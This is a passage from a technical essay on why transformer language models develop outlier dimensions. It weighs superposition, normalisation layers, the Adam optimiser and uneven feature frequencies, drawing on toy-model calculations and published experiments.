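The write gate controls how strongly each token changes the memory, and the delta correction removes old information before writing new information in its place.

In the first model, restoring the channel's average undid 99.7% of the damage. This is good evidence that the channel acts like a bias, at least in the softmax models.

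It is much weaker evidence about why the channel exists. A trained model's weights adapt to any large constant in its input, so deleting the constant can be disastrous whatever made it grow. Replacing the constant with its average would also be nearly harmless, even if the constant had nothing to do with interference.

The channel appears to play a role in attention. In the first model, deleting it only where it feeds the queries and keys raised perplexity to 280.51, while deleting it only where it feeds the values raised perplexity to 16.86. Queries and keys determine how much attention each token receives. A constant part q_0 in every query adds q_0·k_j to the score of token j, so an attention head can favour certain tokens whatever the current token is. A constant part in every key adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels (ignoring the rotations that encode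 position). Neither effect is equivalent to subtracting a threshold from a feature's readout.

The differences between mixers are also hard to explain by interference alone. All 11 models have the same width and training recipe, so they presumably face similar pressure to store features in superposition. Yet deleting the channel raised perplexity by 2,765% in the first model and by only 9.9% in the last, and the models with decay generally had weaker outlier channels. The study suggests that decay already helps a model focus on a subset of tokens, which makes a large channel less necessary, but it does not test this.

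The experiment doesn't rule out that the channel plays a filtering role elsewhere. It changed only the mixer's input, so the feedforward blocks still received the original channel, and a threshold on individual features would be most useful in those blocks. It also didn't compare models with and without biases.

Interference could therefore lead to a large constant, but only if features overlap enough to need a threshold and the output bias is missing or penalized. Superposition alone isn't enough, because the standard toy model can use its output bias instead. Even when both conditions hold, the result is a constant direction, which isn't necessarily an outlier dimension. For example, a constant vector of length 4.5 spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates adds only 0.14 to each.

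## Can normalisation produce outliers without superposition?

In a model with no output bias, a constant in the hidden state can serve as the threshold that filters out interference. With normalisation, a constant can also preserve the strengths of features. This second use doesn't depend on interference, so it exists even when every feature has its own dimension.

### How normalisation hides a feature's strength

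RMSNorm divides a hidden state by its root mean square, so it maps h and 2h to the same vector. If only feature 1 is active, with strength x, the hidden state is xW_1. Leaving out the learned gain, its normalised version is √m·W_1/|W_1|, which does not depend on x. A decoder can therefore detect that feature 1 is present, but not whether its strength is 0.5 or 1.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, state that normalisation makes all positive rescalings of a vector indistinguishable. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this effect in transformers "layernorm blindness", because each layer adds its output to the residual stream without access to the stream's length. Zhang and Sennrich consider this invariance a benefit because it implicitly adapts the learning rate.

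Losing information about a feature's strength greatly increases a toy model's error. When strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 and only one feature is active, a model that can't tell its strength does best by always outputting 0.5 for that feature. The expected squared error is then 1/12, or 0.083, about five times the error of the best pentagon.

### A constant coordinate restores the strength

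Now add one coordinate with a fixed value c, so that the hidden state is (x, c). After normalisation the feature's coordinate is

√2·x / √(x² + c²)

If c is large, the divisor hardly depends on x, so the result is nearly proportional to x. If it were exactly proportional, strengths of 1 and 0.5 would give results in the ratio 2. The ratio is 1.58 with c = 1 and 1.99 with c = 10.

The table gives the decoder weight that minimises the expected squared error for a lone feature, and the remaining error. The decoder here has no bias or ReLU.

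| Constant c | Ratio of values for strengths 1 and 0.5 | Best decoder weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.88 | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.51 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 7.09 | below 0.000001 |

A large constant shrinks the feature, so the decoder has to multiply by roughly c/√2 to restore it. A constant of 1, no larger than the strongest possible feature, removes 97% of the error, so increasing it further helps little. The calculation therefore explains a constant somewhat larger than the signal, but not one thousands of times larger.

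Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, prove a general version. For any bounded set of N-dimensional states and any linear map, one extra coordinate of size M lets a network with RMSNorm approximate the map with an error that shrinks as 1/M². The decoder weights grow at most in proportion to M, and the decoder ignores the extra coordinate. Ni and colleagues also show that the one-hidden-layer networks they study can't approximate some target functions without the extra coordinate.

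Ni and colleagues get the same effect as one large value by using r extra coordinates of ordinary size, with an error that shrinks as 1/r. The scaling in RMSNorm depends only on the total squared length, so 100 coordinates equal to 1 contribute as much as a single coordinate equal to 10. As with a threshold, the constant direction need not be an outlier dimension.

### A larger model with no overlap

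A hidden state with 1,000 coordinates can hold 999 features in one coordinate each, leaving the last coordinate free. If ten features are active on average, the length of the feature part varies by about 21% from input to input, so normalisation distorts the feature strengths by about that much. Setting the free coordinate to a constant 5 cuts the variation in the divisor to 2.5%. The decoder weights rise only from 0.06 to 0.17, because a normalised state with 1,000 coordinates is already long.

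That constant is 87 times the root mean square of an ordinary coordinate. The largest mean absolute value among the coordinates is 1,000 times the median, whereas Vemula measured a ratio of 34 in a transformer. By either measure the model has an outlier dimension, even though none of its features overlap.

Overlap would make little difference to the useful size of a constant that preserves feature strengths. If the feature vectors have length 1 and sum to roughly zero, the average squared length of Wx depends on how many features are active and how strongly, but hardly at all on how many exist. As features are added at fixed total activity, this constant should therefore stay about the same size, whereas one that serves as a threshold should grow. Weight decay also affects the two differently, because a larger threshold constant allows smaller reading weights, while a larger strength-preserving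 constant requires larger ones.

A constant helps less when many features are active at once. With a thousand active, the length of the state varies by only about 2%, so there is little to correct unless something else makes it vary.

The model also needs a source for the constant, either a bias before the normalisation or an input that is always on. Without either, the model normalises only Wx, so doubling all the features leaves the normalised state unchanged, whatever W is.

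A normalised toy model could shrink its features instead of growing an outlier. In practice RMSNorm adds a small number ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, and this has exactly the same effect on the divisor as an extra constant of length √(mε). With m = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that length is about 0.03, so feature vectors of length 0.006 would keep their strengths as well as vectors of length 1 do beside a constant of 5.

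### What LayerNorm changes

In the two-coordinate example, LayerNorm's mean subtraction makes the strength x impossible to recover, however large the constant c is. Subtracting the mean of (x, c) leaves (x − c)/2 and (c − x)/2, which normalise to −1 and 1 for every x below c.

Adding the constants c and −c solves the problem because they cancel in the mean. For the state (x, c, −c), the ratio is 1.80 with c = 1 and 2.00 with c = 10. Ni and colleagues use such pairs in their proofs for LayerNorm, so these proofs need two extra coordinates where RMSNorm needs one.

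In a wide state, a single large coordinate works almost as well as a pair because it shifts the mean very little. But adding the same constant to every coordinate has no effect, because LayerNorm subtracts it.

### Outliers that rescale everything else

The idea that a network might use a large value to control a normaliser was applied to image generators before language models. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) investigates blob-shaped artefacts in images from a generator that normalises each feature map separately. It proposes that the generator creates a strong local spike to dominate a map's statistics, which lets it set the signal strength elsewhere in the map. When the researchers removed the normalisation, the blobs disappeared completely.

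Qiu and colleagues extend this idea to transformers and call it outlier-driven rescaling. Their hypothesis covers attention sinks as well as outlier dimensions, because softmax is also a normalisation. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

An outlier that rescales the other components can vary between tokens, changing the normalisation divisor and making those components weaker on some tokens than on others. Preserving strengths instead requires a constant component, so that every input has the same divisor.

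Because the gain on an outlier dimension is tiny, the outlier's output stays small and nearly constant. Suppose a state has 2,047 entries of magnitude 1 and one entry of 100. After normalisation the ordinary entries are 0.41 and the outlier is 41, which a gain of 0.006 then reduces to 0.25. If the outlier doubles to 200, the ordinary entries fall to 0.22, while the outlier's output rises only to 0.26. The network can thus nearly halve all the other entries while barely changing the outlier's output. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the outlier makes up a fraction r of the state's length and its gain is negligible, the root mean square of the output is at most √(1 − r²) times the largest gain.

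In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found a gain as low as 0.004 on dimension 304, which was persistently large. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a vision model's final layer normalisation similarly learned to scale down dimensions that were large across patches and images.

Small gains aren't necessary for outliers to form, however. He et al. trained transformers of about 130 million parameters with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, and with RMSNorm without a trainable gain. All developed outliers, and the version without a gain had the highest kurtosis. The next layer's weights can shrink an outlier just as well as a gain can.

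### Replacing the normaliser

To test the hypothesis, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, replacing RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh in some of them. Dynamic Tanh computes γ·tanh(αx) + β for each entry separately, so a large value in one entry does not affect the others.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
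| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| RMSNorm, gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention, second gate | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

Without normalisation, the peak activation falls from 6,000 to 73. This peak is the largest value on any token, so the fall includes massive activations as well as outlier dimensions. Models with gated attention give a cleaner comparison, because the gate suppresses massive activations and leaves mainly outlier dimensions. In these models, the peak falls from 2,800 to 32.

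The higher loss is harder to interpret. Dynamic Tanh without gates converged only at the lowest of the four learning rates that Qiu and colleagues tried, and they list no RMSNorm model at that rate. Some of the gap between 1.964 and 2.216 may therefore come from the lower learning rate. The results with gates are better evidence for the hypothesis. Adding one gate in the attention layers and another after each Dynamic Tanh, both of which explicitly rescale the signal, lowers the loss to 1.969.

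### Clipping, PreAffine and GatedNorm

Qiu and colleagues also kept the normaliser and limited the outliers directly by capping values in the residual stream. In the ordinary model, training diverged with a cap of 10 or 100. With a cap of 1,000, the final loss was 1.970, 0.006 higher than without a cap. With gated attention, training converged even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Most of the instability evidently came from disturbing attention sinks and massive activations. Outlier dimensions seem to help a little, but a model can do almost as well without them.

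PreAffine is a vector of learned scales that multiplies the hidden state just before RMSNorm. It lets the model enlarge a coordinate inside the normaliser without storing a large value in the residual stream. Adding it to the model with gated attention reduced the peak activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In one dimension of a PreAffine model, the scale before normalisation reached 7.19, while the gain after it was only 0.06. The large value had moved from the activations into the weights, where it could still enlarge the divisor.

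GatedNorm instead multiplies each normalised entry by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalised state. It reduced the peak to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In a larger model with GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the gains no longer suppressed any coordinate strongly. A simpler gate that scales all entries by the same number reduced outlier dimensions about as much but didn't lower the loss.

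The GatedNorm result suggests that outliers serve more to rescale the signal than to preserve its original strength. RMSNorm removes the state's length before the gate receives it, so the gate can't easily restore that length, but it can strengthen or weaken the signal according to its content. If outliers existed mainly to carry the original length through the normaliser, such a gate should do little to replace them.

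### Are the outliers necessary?

Experiments have removed most of the outliers from transformers without hurting performance, although Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training them. A transformer block designed by He and colleagues omits the usual normalisation layers. It scales down each layer's output and has a separate mechanism, usually normalisation of the queries and keys, to stop attention from collapsing onto single tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model using this block reached the same perplexity as a standard model, 13.9, with kurtosis up to 10,000 times lower. At 7 billion parameters, its kurtosis stayed below 10 while the standard model's exceeded 600, and their losses were about the same.

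In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The standard design had a peak activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. With Dynamic Tanh, the peak was 153 and the perplexity 10.0, without the large loss penalty that Qiu and colleagues saw. Learning rates may explain the disagreement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a baseline rate of 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for their baseline, and their Dynamic Tanh model converged at 0.0005, which is close to the rate used here. Outliers may make high learning rates tolerable without being needed for good performance, though the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

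Adding more normalisation can also make outliers smaller. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, the peak dropped to 520 and the perplexity to 9.8. Normalising a block's output prevents any single block from adding an enormous value to the residual stream.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tested how much of a large value's importance comes from its effect on the normalisation divisor. They deleted the four largest entries of the first token's hidden state at each full attention layer, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4% across six models. Deleting these entries also shrinks the divisor, which makes all the other entries larger after normalisation. The deletion still did substantial damage in a control experiment that kept the original divisor, so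 rescaling can't fully explain why these values matter. However, they are massive activations on one token, and outlier dimensions may behave differently.

### Normalising queries and keys

An attention layer compares tokens by taking the inner product of a query and a key, |q||k| cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Query-key normalisation divides each query and key by its own size, so only the angle and the learned gains affect the score.

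Vemula tested this in June 2026 on transformers trained with the same text, optimiser and token budget. At 290 million parameters, the standard model's largest coordinate had a mean absolute value 28.3 times the median. Normalising queries and keys reduced this ratio to 6.8, with about the same validation loss. The ratio also fell at 160 million parameters.

This ratio is more direct evidence about outlier dimensions than a peak activation. The standard model's dominant coordinate was about as large on the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it was not a massive activation confined to that token. The evidence comes only from small models, with one training run per configuration.

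The rescaling hypothesis would explain why query-key normalisation shrinks outliers without eliminating them. If an outlier's own gain is close to zero, the outlier affects the queries only by multiplying the rest of the layer's input by some factor s. The query is then s times what it would otherwise be, and normalising the query cancels s. The same is true of keys. The outlier can therefore no longer change attention scores by rescaling the input, but it can still rescale the values and the inputs to the feedforward blocks. But query-key normalisation also stops attention scores from growing too large during training, which could reduce outliers for a different reason.

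Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar effect on peak activations. In their model with normalised block outputs, the peak fell from 520 to 92 when they normalised only the queries and keys instead of the whole block input.

Tao and colleagues show that models use the lengths of key vectors when the architecture keeps them. In models with 190 million parameters, they shuffled these lengths between sequences without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with query-key normalisation. Language models therefore benefit from controlling these lengths, for reasons that need not involve interference.

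Vemula also tried to make the outlier unnecessary by adding a second residual stream, which kept the representation that produces the final prediction separate from intermediate work. The outlier reappeared in the new stream with a ratio of 7.0 and was much more concentrated on the first token.

### The same data with different outliers

The models in these comparisons train on the same text and have nearly the same number of parameters, so the number of features worth storing per dimension should be about the same. Yet replacing RMSNorm with a different function lowers the peak activation from 6,000 to 73, and normalising queries and keys lowers the fixed-coordinate ratio from 28.3 to 6.8. If superposition were sufficient to produce outliers, the outliers should persist after changes like these.

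None of these studies measured superposition, and changing the normaliser might also change how many features a model stores or how much they overlap. This is a serious concern for the Dynamic Tanh model with a loss of 2.216, which may have learned fewer features. It is less of a concern for the results of He and colleagues and of Vemula, because their models with small outliers predicted text about as well as the others.

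The evidence doesn't settle whether outliers require superposition. The calculation with 999 perpendicular features shows that a large constant can reduce a normalised model's error without superposition, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

Superposition could still contribute if interference is one reason a network needs to rescale its features. A normalised toy model could test this by adding features while total activity stays fixed. If the model's constant grew, the need to preserve feature strengths would not explain the growth, and crowding would be the more likely cause.

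## Can superposition single out one coordinate?

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate, whereas superposition concerns the angles between feature vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not those angles. In the standard toy model, superposition could therefore produce at most a direction with unusually large activations. Something else, most likely the Adam optimiser, would have to align that direction with a coordinate.

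### Rotating the hidden space

The standard toy model computes x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so its loss depends on W only through WᵀW. A rotation of the hidden space is a matrix R with RᵀR = I, and it turns W into RW. Then

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

so the rotated model has the same outputs and the same loss. If one model has a heavy direction along its first coordinate, equally good models have it at every other angle.

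Plain gradient descent doesn't favour any of these models. The gradient at RW is R times the gradient at W, so with learning rate η, one step from the rotated weights leads to

RW − ηR∇L(W) = R(W − η∇L(W))

Two runs that start from W and RW and see the same data therefore remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. Momentum and ordinary weight decay preserve this symmetry, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights would break it. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, all starting orientations are equally likely, so all final orientations are too.

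Any heavy direction would therefore lie at a random angle to the coordinate axes. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest entry of a random direction is typically about 0.11 of its length, and the median entry is about 0.02. Even if a constant along that direction were far larger than everything else, the largest coordinate would be only about five times the median one. In Vemula's larger standard transformer, it is 28 times the median.

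Very small toy models are more likely than larger ones to show an outlier dimension by chance in a single run. In two dimensions, a random direction lies within 5° of a coordinate axis in one run out of nine, and one coordinate is then at least 11 times as large as the other.

### How Adam distinguishes coordinates

Adam scales the step for each parameter separately. It changes a parameter by

−η·a/(√v + ε)

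where a is a running average of that parameter's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two parameters have the gradient (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves them by −η(1, 0.1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves them by −η(1, 1), which is 39° away from the gradient descent step. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (1.005, 0), the two steps point in the same direction, so the path of training under Adam depends on the choice of coordinates.

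That first step turns away from the axes, so it doesn't explain why large values would line up with them. A steady gradient beside a noisy one gives a better clue. Suppose the gradient is always 0.01 in one direction and alternates between 1 and −1 in a perpendicular direction. If each direction has its own coordinate, Adam moves by η per step in the steady direction, because it divides 0.01 by 0.01. If both directions lie at 45° to the coordinates, the noise enters both coordinates' running averages of the squared gradient, and Adam moves by only 0.014η per step in the steady direction. Adam therefore moves about 70 times as far in the steady direction when that direction has its own coordinate, whereas gradient descent moves by 0.01η in either case.

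This calculation shows how alignment could arise, but not that it arises this way in a transformer. Adam also treats all coordinates alike, because swapping two of them swaps their updates. Adam can favour coordinates over the directions between them, but chance or something else in the model must determine which coordinate becomes large.

### Large values follow the coordinates of the weights

In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues asked why Dettmers's outliers line up with coordinates. They used a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. Exceeding 6 once in a batch is a much looser criterion than Dettmers's.

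Experiments first ruled out two other explanations for the heavy tails. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the tails, and if anything made them heavier. Rounding errors were not responsible either, since rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss.

They then trained a transformer with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. Every layer used the same rotation, so the layers still shared one set of coordinates, but it was different from the stream's. Kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3, and the loss matched that of the ordinary model. But in the coordinates that the layers used for their weights, the tails were about as heavy as before. So the large values followed the coordinates of the weights, which are the ones in which Adam scales its steps.

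When each layer had its own random rotation, the layers showed only small tails in their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers build up the outliers together. They attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because they hadn't tried another optimiser.

Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. The two models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

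Caples and Neuhaus conclude that Adam causes outlier channels. Their experiment supports this if "outlier channel" means a large coordinate. But kurtosis would be near 3 even if the SGD model had an equally heavy direction at a random angle, so the result doesn't show that SGD prevents heavy directions.

### Alignment and existence

He and colleagues derive an identity that helps to separate the two questions. Scale the hidden states so that their average squared entry is 1, and let K be the kurtosis of the coordinates' root mean squares. In terms of the eigenvalues λ of E[hhᵀ], the identity is

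λ_1² + … + λ_m² = mK + Σ_{i≠j} (E[h_i h_j])²

The left side is large whenever a heavy direction exists, and rotation doesn't change it. Rotation only shifts the total between the two terms on the right. For example, if one of 100 directions carries half of the mean square, the left side is about 2,525. If that direction lies along one coordinate, K is about 25 and the last term is zero. If it points equally along all 100 coordinates, K is 1 and the last term is about 2,425.

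The left side is also the average squared inner product between the hidden states of different inputs, so a nearly constant direction makes those states more similar. He and colleagues observed this in a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer. In the layer where kurtosis peaked above 1,000, the average similarity between inputs peaked above 0.8, so that layer had a heavy direction as well as a large coordinate. They note that the link between kurtosis and similarity depends on whether the optimiser scales each parameter separately. This would be expected if such optimisers cause the heavy direction to align with a coordinate.

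The distinction matters when reading Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, who provide the widest comparison of Adam with its relatives. They introduced OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated coordinates and then rotates the step back. They also added 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax, so that a head can attend to nothing. These are their results for transformers with 130 million parameters, all with the modified softmax and a normalisation layer that has a single gain:

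| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

Like Adam, RMSProp divides each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, but it doesn't average the gradients themselves. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.

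OrthoAdam cut the largest activation to a tenth, but this is weak evidence that the large direction shrank, because rotation alone would cut it almost as much. In a state with 768 entries, the usual width for a model of this size, rotating a value of 432 to a random angle leaves a largest entry of about 50. The SGD figures are too small for rotation alone to explain, though all activations may have been smaller in those models.

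Their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is more informative. OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced its largest activation after the first token from 7,051 to 132. Rotation alone would have left roughly 600, assuming a width of about 2,000. The softmax change probably contributed little, because by itself it lowered the same quantity only from 1,015 to 968 in a 130-million-parameter model. OrthoAdam therefore seems to affect the size of the large activation vector as well as its direction.

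The softmax mattered more on the first token. With an ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis only from 515 to 446 on that token, but from 142 to 20 on the others. Outlier dimensions and massive activations evidently respond to different changes.

Alignment can come from sources other than Adam. Under OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381 when Kaul and colleagues gave the normalisation layer a separate gain for each coordinate, and to 323 when they restored the ordinary softmax. The first result is consistent with the symmetry argument, since the gains single out coordinates. The second is puzzling, since attention weights over tokens don't single out any hidden coordinate, so something else in that setup must have done so.

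### The bigram-backcopy task

The length of the hidden state doesn't change under rotation, so measuring it gives more direct evidence about whether outliers exist. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, measured this length in small transformers with up to three layers. They used an artificial training task called bigram-backcopy, which combines a guessing rule with a copying rule.

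Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from pairs of characters in Shakespeare. But after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one just before the trigger. For example, "a" and then "t" are followed by another "a".

In a one-layer model, the feedforward block learned the character pairs and the attention head did the copying. The head isn't needed after an ordinary character, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. It therefore attended to the start token and read almost nothing from it.

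In models with three or more layers, the start token's hidden state also became much longer than the others. Its length grew steadily under Adam. With SGD, the head still attended to the start token, but the token's hidden state was no longer unusually long. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU also removed the extra length.

A rotation would have left the length unchanged, so alignment alone can't explain this result. Adam and the softmax both helped create the large value, but it occurs on one special token, so it corresponds to a massive activation rather than an outlier dimension. The experiment didn't vary the number of features, so it provides no evidence that superposition contributed.

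### Muon and other recent optimisers

More recent work tests alignment in language models of practical size, much of it using Muon, an optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. Muon factors the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the amounts of stretching and U and V hold the directions, and uses UVᵀ as the step. If the hidden space rotates by R, the step becomes RUVᵀ. Muon therefore has the same rotational symmetry as gradient descent, but it trains faster than SGD.

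Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their full recipe combines Muon with two changes to the architecture. One is a normalisation layer with a single gain. The other is a learned matrix after the token embeddings, which spreads out any large coordinates that develop there. They use this matrix because they still train the embeddings themselves with Adam, to save time. The results after 100 billion tokens were:

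| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam in most of the network barely helped. Adding only one of the two architectural changes still left excess kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on the change. The symmetry argument explains this pattern, since separate gains and Adam-trained embeddings each give the residual stream preferred coordinates, and the full recipe removes the influence of both. Kurtosis stayed low when Park and colleagues extended the full recipe to a trillion tokens.

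This is strong evidence that a good language model doesn't need large coordinates, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need heavy directions. Park and colleagues counted entries as massive activations if they were more than six standard deviations from the mean, a test that would miss a heavy direction spread over many coordinates. In attention heads that focused on the first token, the large query and key values had spread over many channels instead of vanishing.

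He et al. had already found a similar benefit from SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates that rotate to follow the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Their models kept the usual normalisation before each layer, and they suggest that extreme outliers come from combining this normalisation with an optimiser that scales each parameter separately.

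Other comparisons fit less well. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers. Muon gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation, and Shampoo gave the highest, above AdamW. Shampoo's corrections to the gradient rotate with the weights, so in its ideal form it shouldn't favour any coordinate. However, Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio near the model's output, where outliers may help predict frequent words, and their normalisation layers could have created preferred coordinates. A higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimiser.

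*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also finds that activations are concentrated in fewer coordinates after training with AdamW than with Muon. Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning seems to matter much less. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two. Caples and Neuhaus expected something similar for SGD. An optimiser that treats all directions alike has no tendency to undo an existing alignment.

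### What keeps a large value large

If Adam favours coordinates in general but no coordinate in particular, the outlier should move when the random seed changes. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found this for massive activations in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. In a 51-million-parameter model, the largest was in channel 207 under one seed and channel 263 under another. Three versions of Pythia-410M with different seeds had no overlap among their top three channels. In the version they followed through training, its top three channels had reached those ranks by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

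The same experiments suggest that Adam helps keep these values large. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights that write to the large channels, while the gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradient was only about a hundredth as strong as the decay. After Adam's scaling, it was stronger than the decay for the large channels but still close to zero for random ones. This resembles the two-parameter example, in which Adam amplifies a weak but steady gradient.

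Weight decay also limits the size directly. Peak magnitude fell roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient about halved the peak. Without decay, the values never peaked during the experiment.

But the optimiser can't fully explain the outlier's size, because normalising queries and keys shrank the outlier in Vemula's transformer without a change of optimiser. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose another reason why large values persist, which doesn't depend on Adam. In four language models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, later layers continued to write to the massive coordinates but read weakly from them, so these layers had little information with which to correct them.

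Even in the layers where the value matrix read massive coordinates most weakly, its squared weights on a typical massive coordinate were still about 30 to 40% of the average. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forced the value matrix to read all directions equally, the massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and other parts of the model read them more weakly instead.

The standard toy model can't separate reading from writing in this way, because it uses the same matrix for both.

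### Adam in the standard toy model

Adam would therefore need an existing heavy direction to create an outlier dimension, and there is little reason to expect such a direction in the standard toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore used Adam to train the toy models whose feature vectors had nearly equal lengths, but they could have missed a small effect on individual coordinates.

Adam might instead align ordinary feature vectors with the coordinates. Different coordinates would then be large on different inputs, which raises kurtosis without creating an outlier dimension. A difference in kurtosis between toy models trained with Adam and SGD would show that Adam favours the coordinate directions, but not that it produced an outlier dimension.

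## Can uneven feature frequencies produce a large direction?

Uneven feature frequencies can produce a large direction, which Adam can then align with a coordinate. A feature that is active on nearly every input adds to the hidden state nearly every time, so the hidden state is, on average, much larger along that feature's direction than along the others, even if the feature's vector has an ordinary length. Word frequencies in language are very uneven, with a few common words making up a large share of any text.

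### One feature that is always active

Suppose that one feature in the standard toy model is active on every input, while each of the others is active with probability p = 0.01. An active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and every feature vector has length 1. The frequent feature has its own dimension, and the others share dimensions in pairs, with the two vectors in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

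The mean square of an active feature's strength is 1/3, so that is what the frequent feature's direction carries. A shared dimension carries about 2 × 0.01 × 1/3, or 0.0067. The ratio is 50, so typical values along the frequent direction are about seven times as large as those along any other, although no weight in the model is unusual. If the frequent feature fires with probability P and the others are packed k to a dimension, the ratio is

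P/(kp)

At a fixed p, superposition makes this direction stand out less. The ratio would be 100 if each rare feature had its own dimension, and 3.4 with 29 features per dimension. But experimenters often create superposition pressure by making features sparser, which makes the direction stand out more. With two features per dimension, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 for all but the frequent feature raises the ratio from 5 to 50. An experimenter could wrongly attribute that increase to superposition.

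Training favors giving the frequent feature its own dimension. If the model dropped the feature, the output bias could supply its average of 0.5, but the expected squared error would be 1/12, about 25 times the error from dropping a rare feature. If the feature shared a dimension, it would interfere with its partner every time the partner fired. A feature with constant strength would need no direction, because the output bias could reproduce it perfectly.

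The result is a large direction, but not necessarily an outlier dimension. If the direction were at a random angle in 1,000 dimensions, the frequent feature's average of 0.5 would add about 0.055 to the most affected coordinate, less than the ordinary root mean square of 0.082. The direction wouldn't stand out in any single coordinate unless something like the Adam optimizer aligned it with one.

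### How training treats frequent features

In Guo and colleagues' toy models, represented features had vectors of nearly equal length when all features fired equally often. They also trained models in which a feature's firing probability falls with its rank i as i^(−ε). With 10,000 features, ten active on average and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature fires about five times as often as the average one.

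Narrow models dropped the rarest features first. Among the represented features, more frequent ones had slightly shorter vectors and biases closer to zero. To explain this, Guo and colleagues measure how many dimensions each feature effectively occupies. This share, the leverage score, lies between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to m. If a feature's share is ℓ, its squared cosines with all the other features add up to about

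1/ℓ − 1

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average share is 0.1, which gives a total of 9. A share of 0.5 would reduce the total to 1. Frequent features get larger shares, so they receive less interference. They therefore need a weaker filter and less extra length to compensate for it. The theory correctly predicts whether each quantity rises or falls with frequency, but it overestimates the size of the change.

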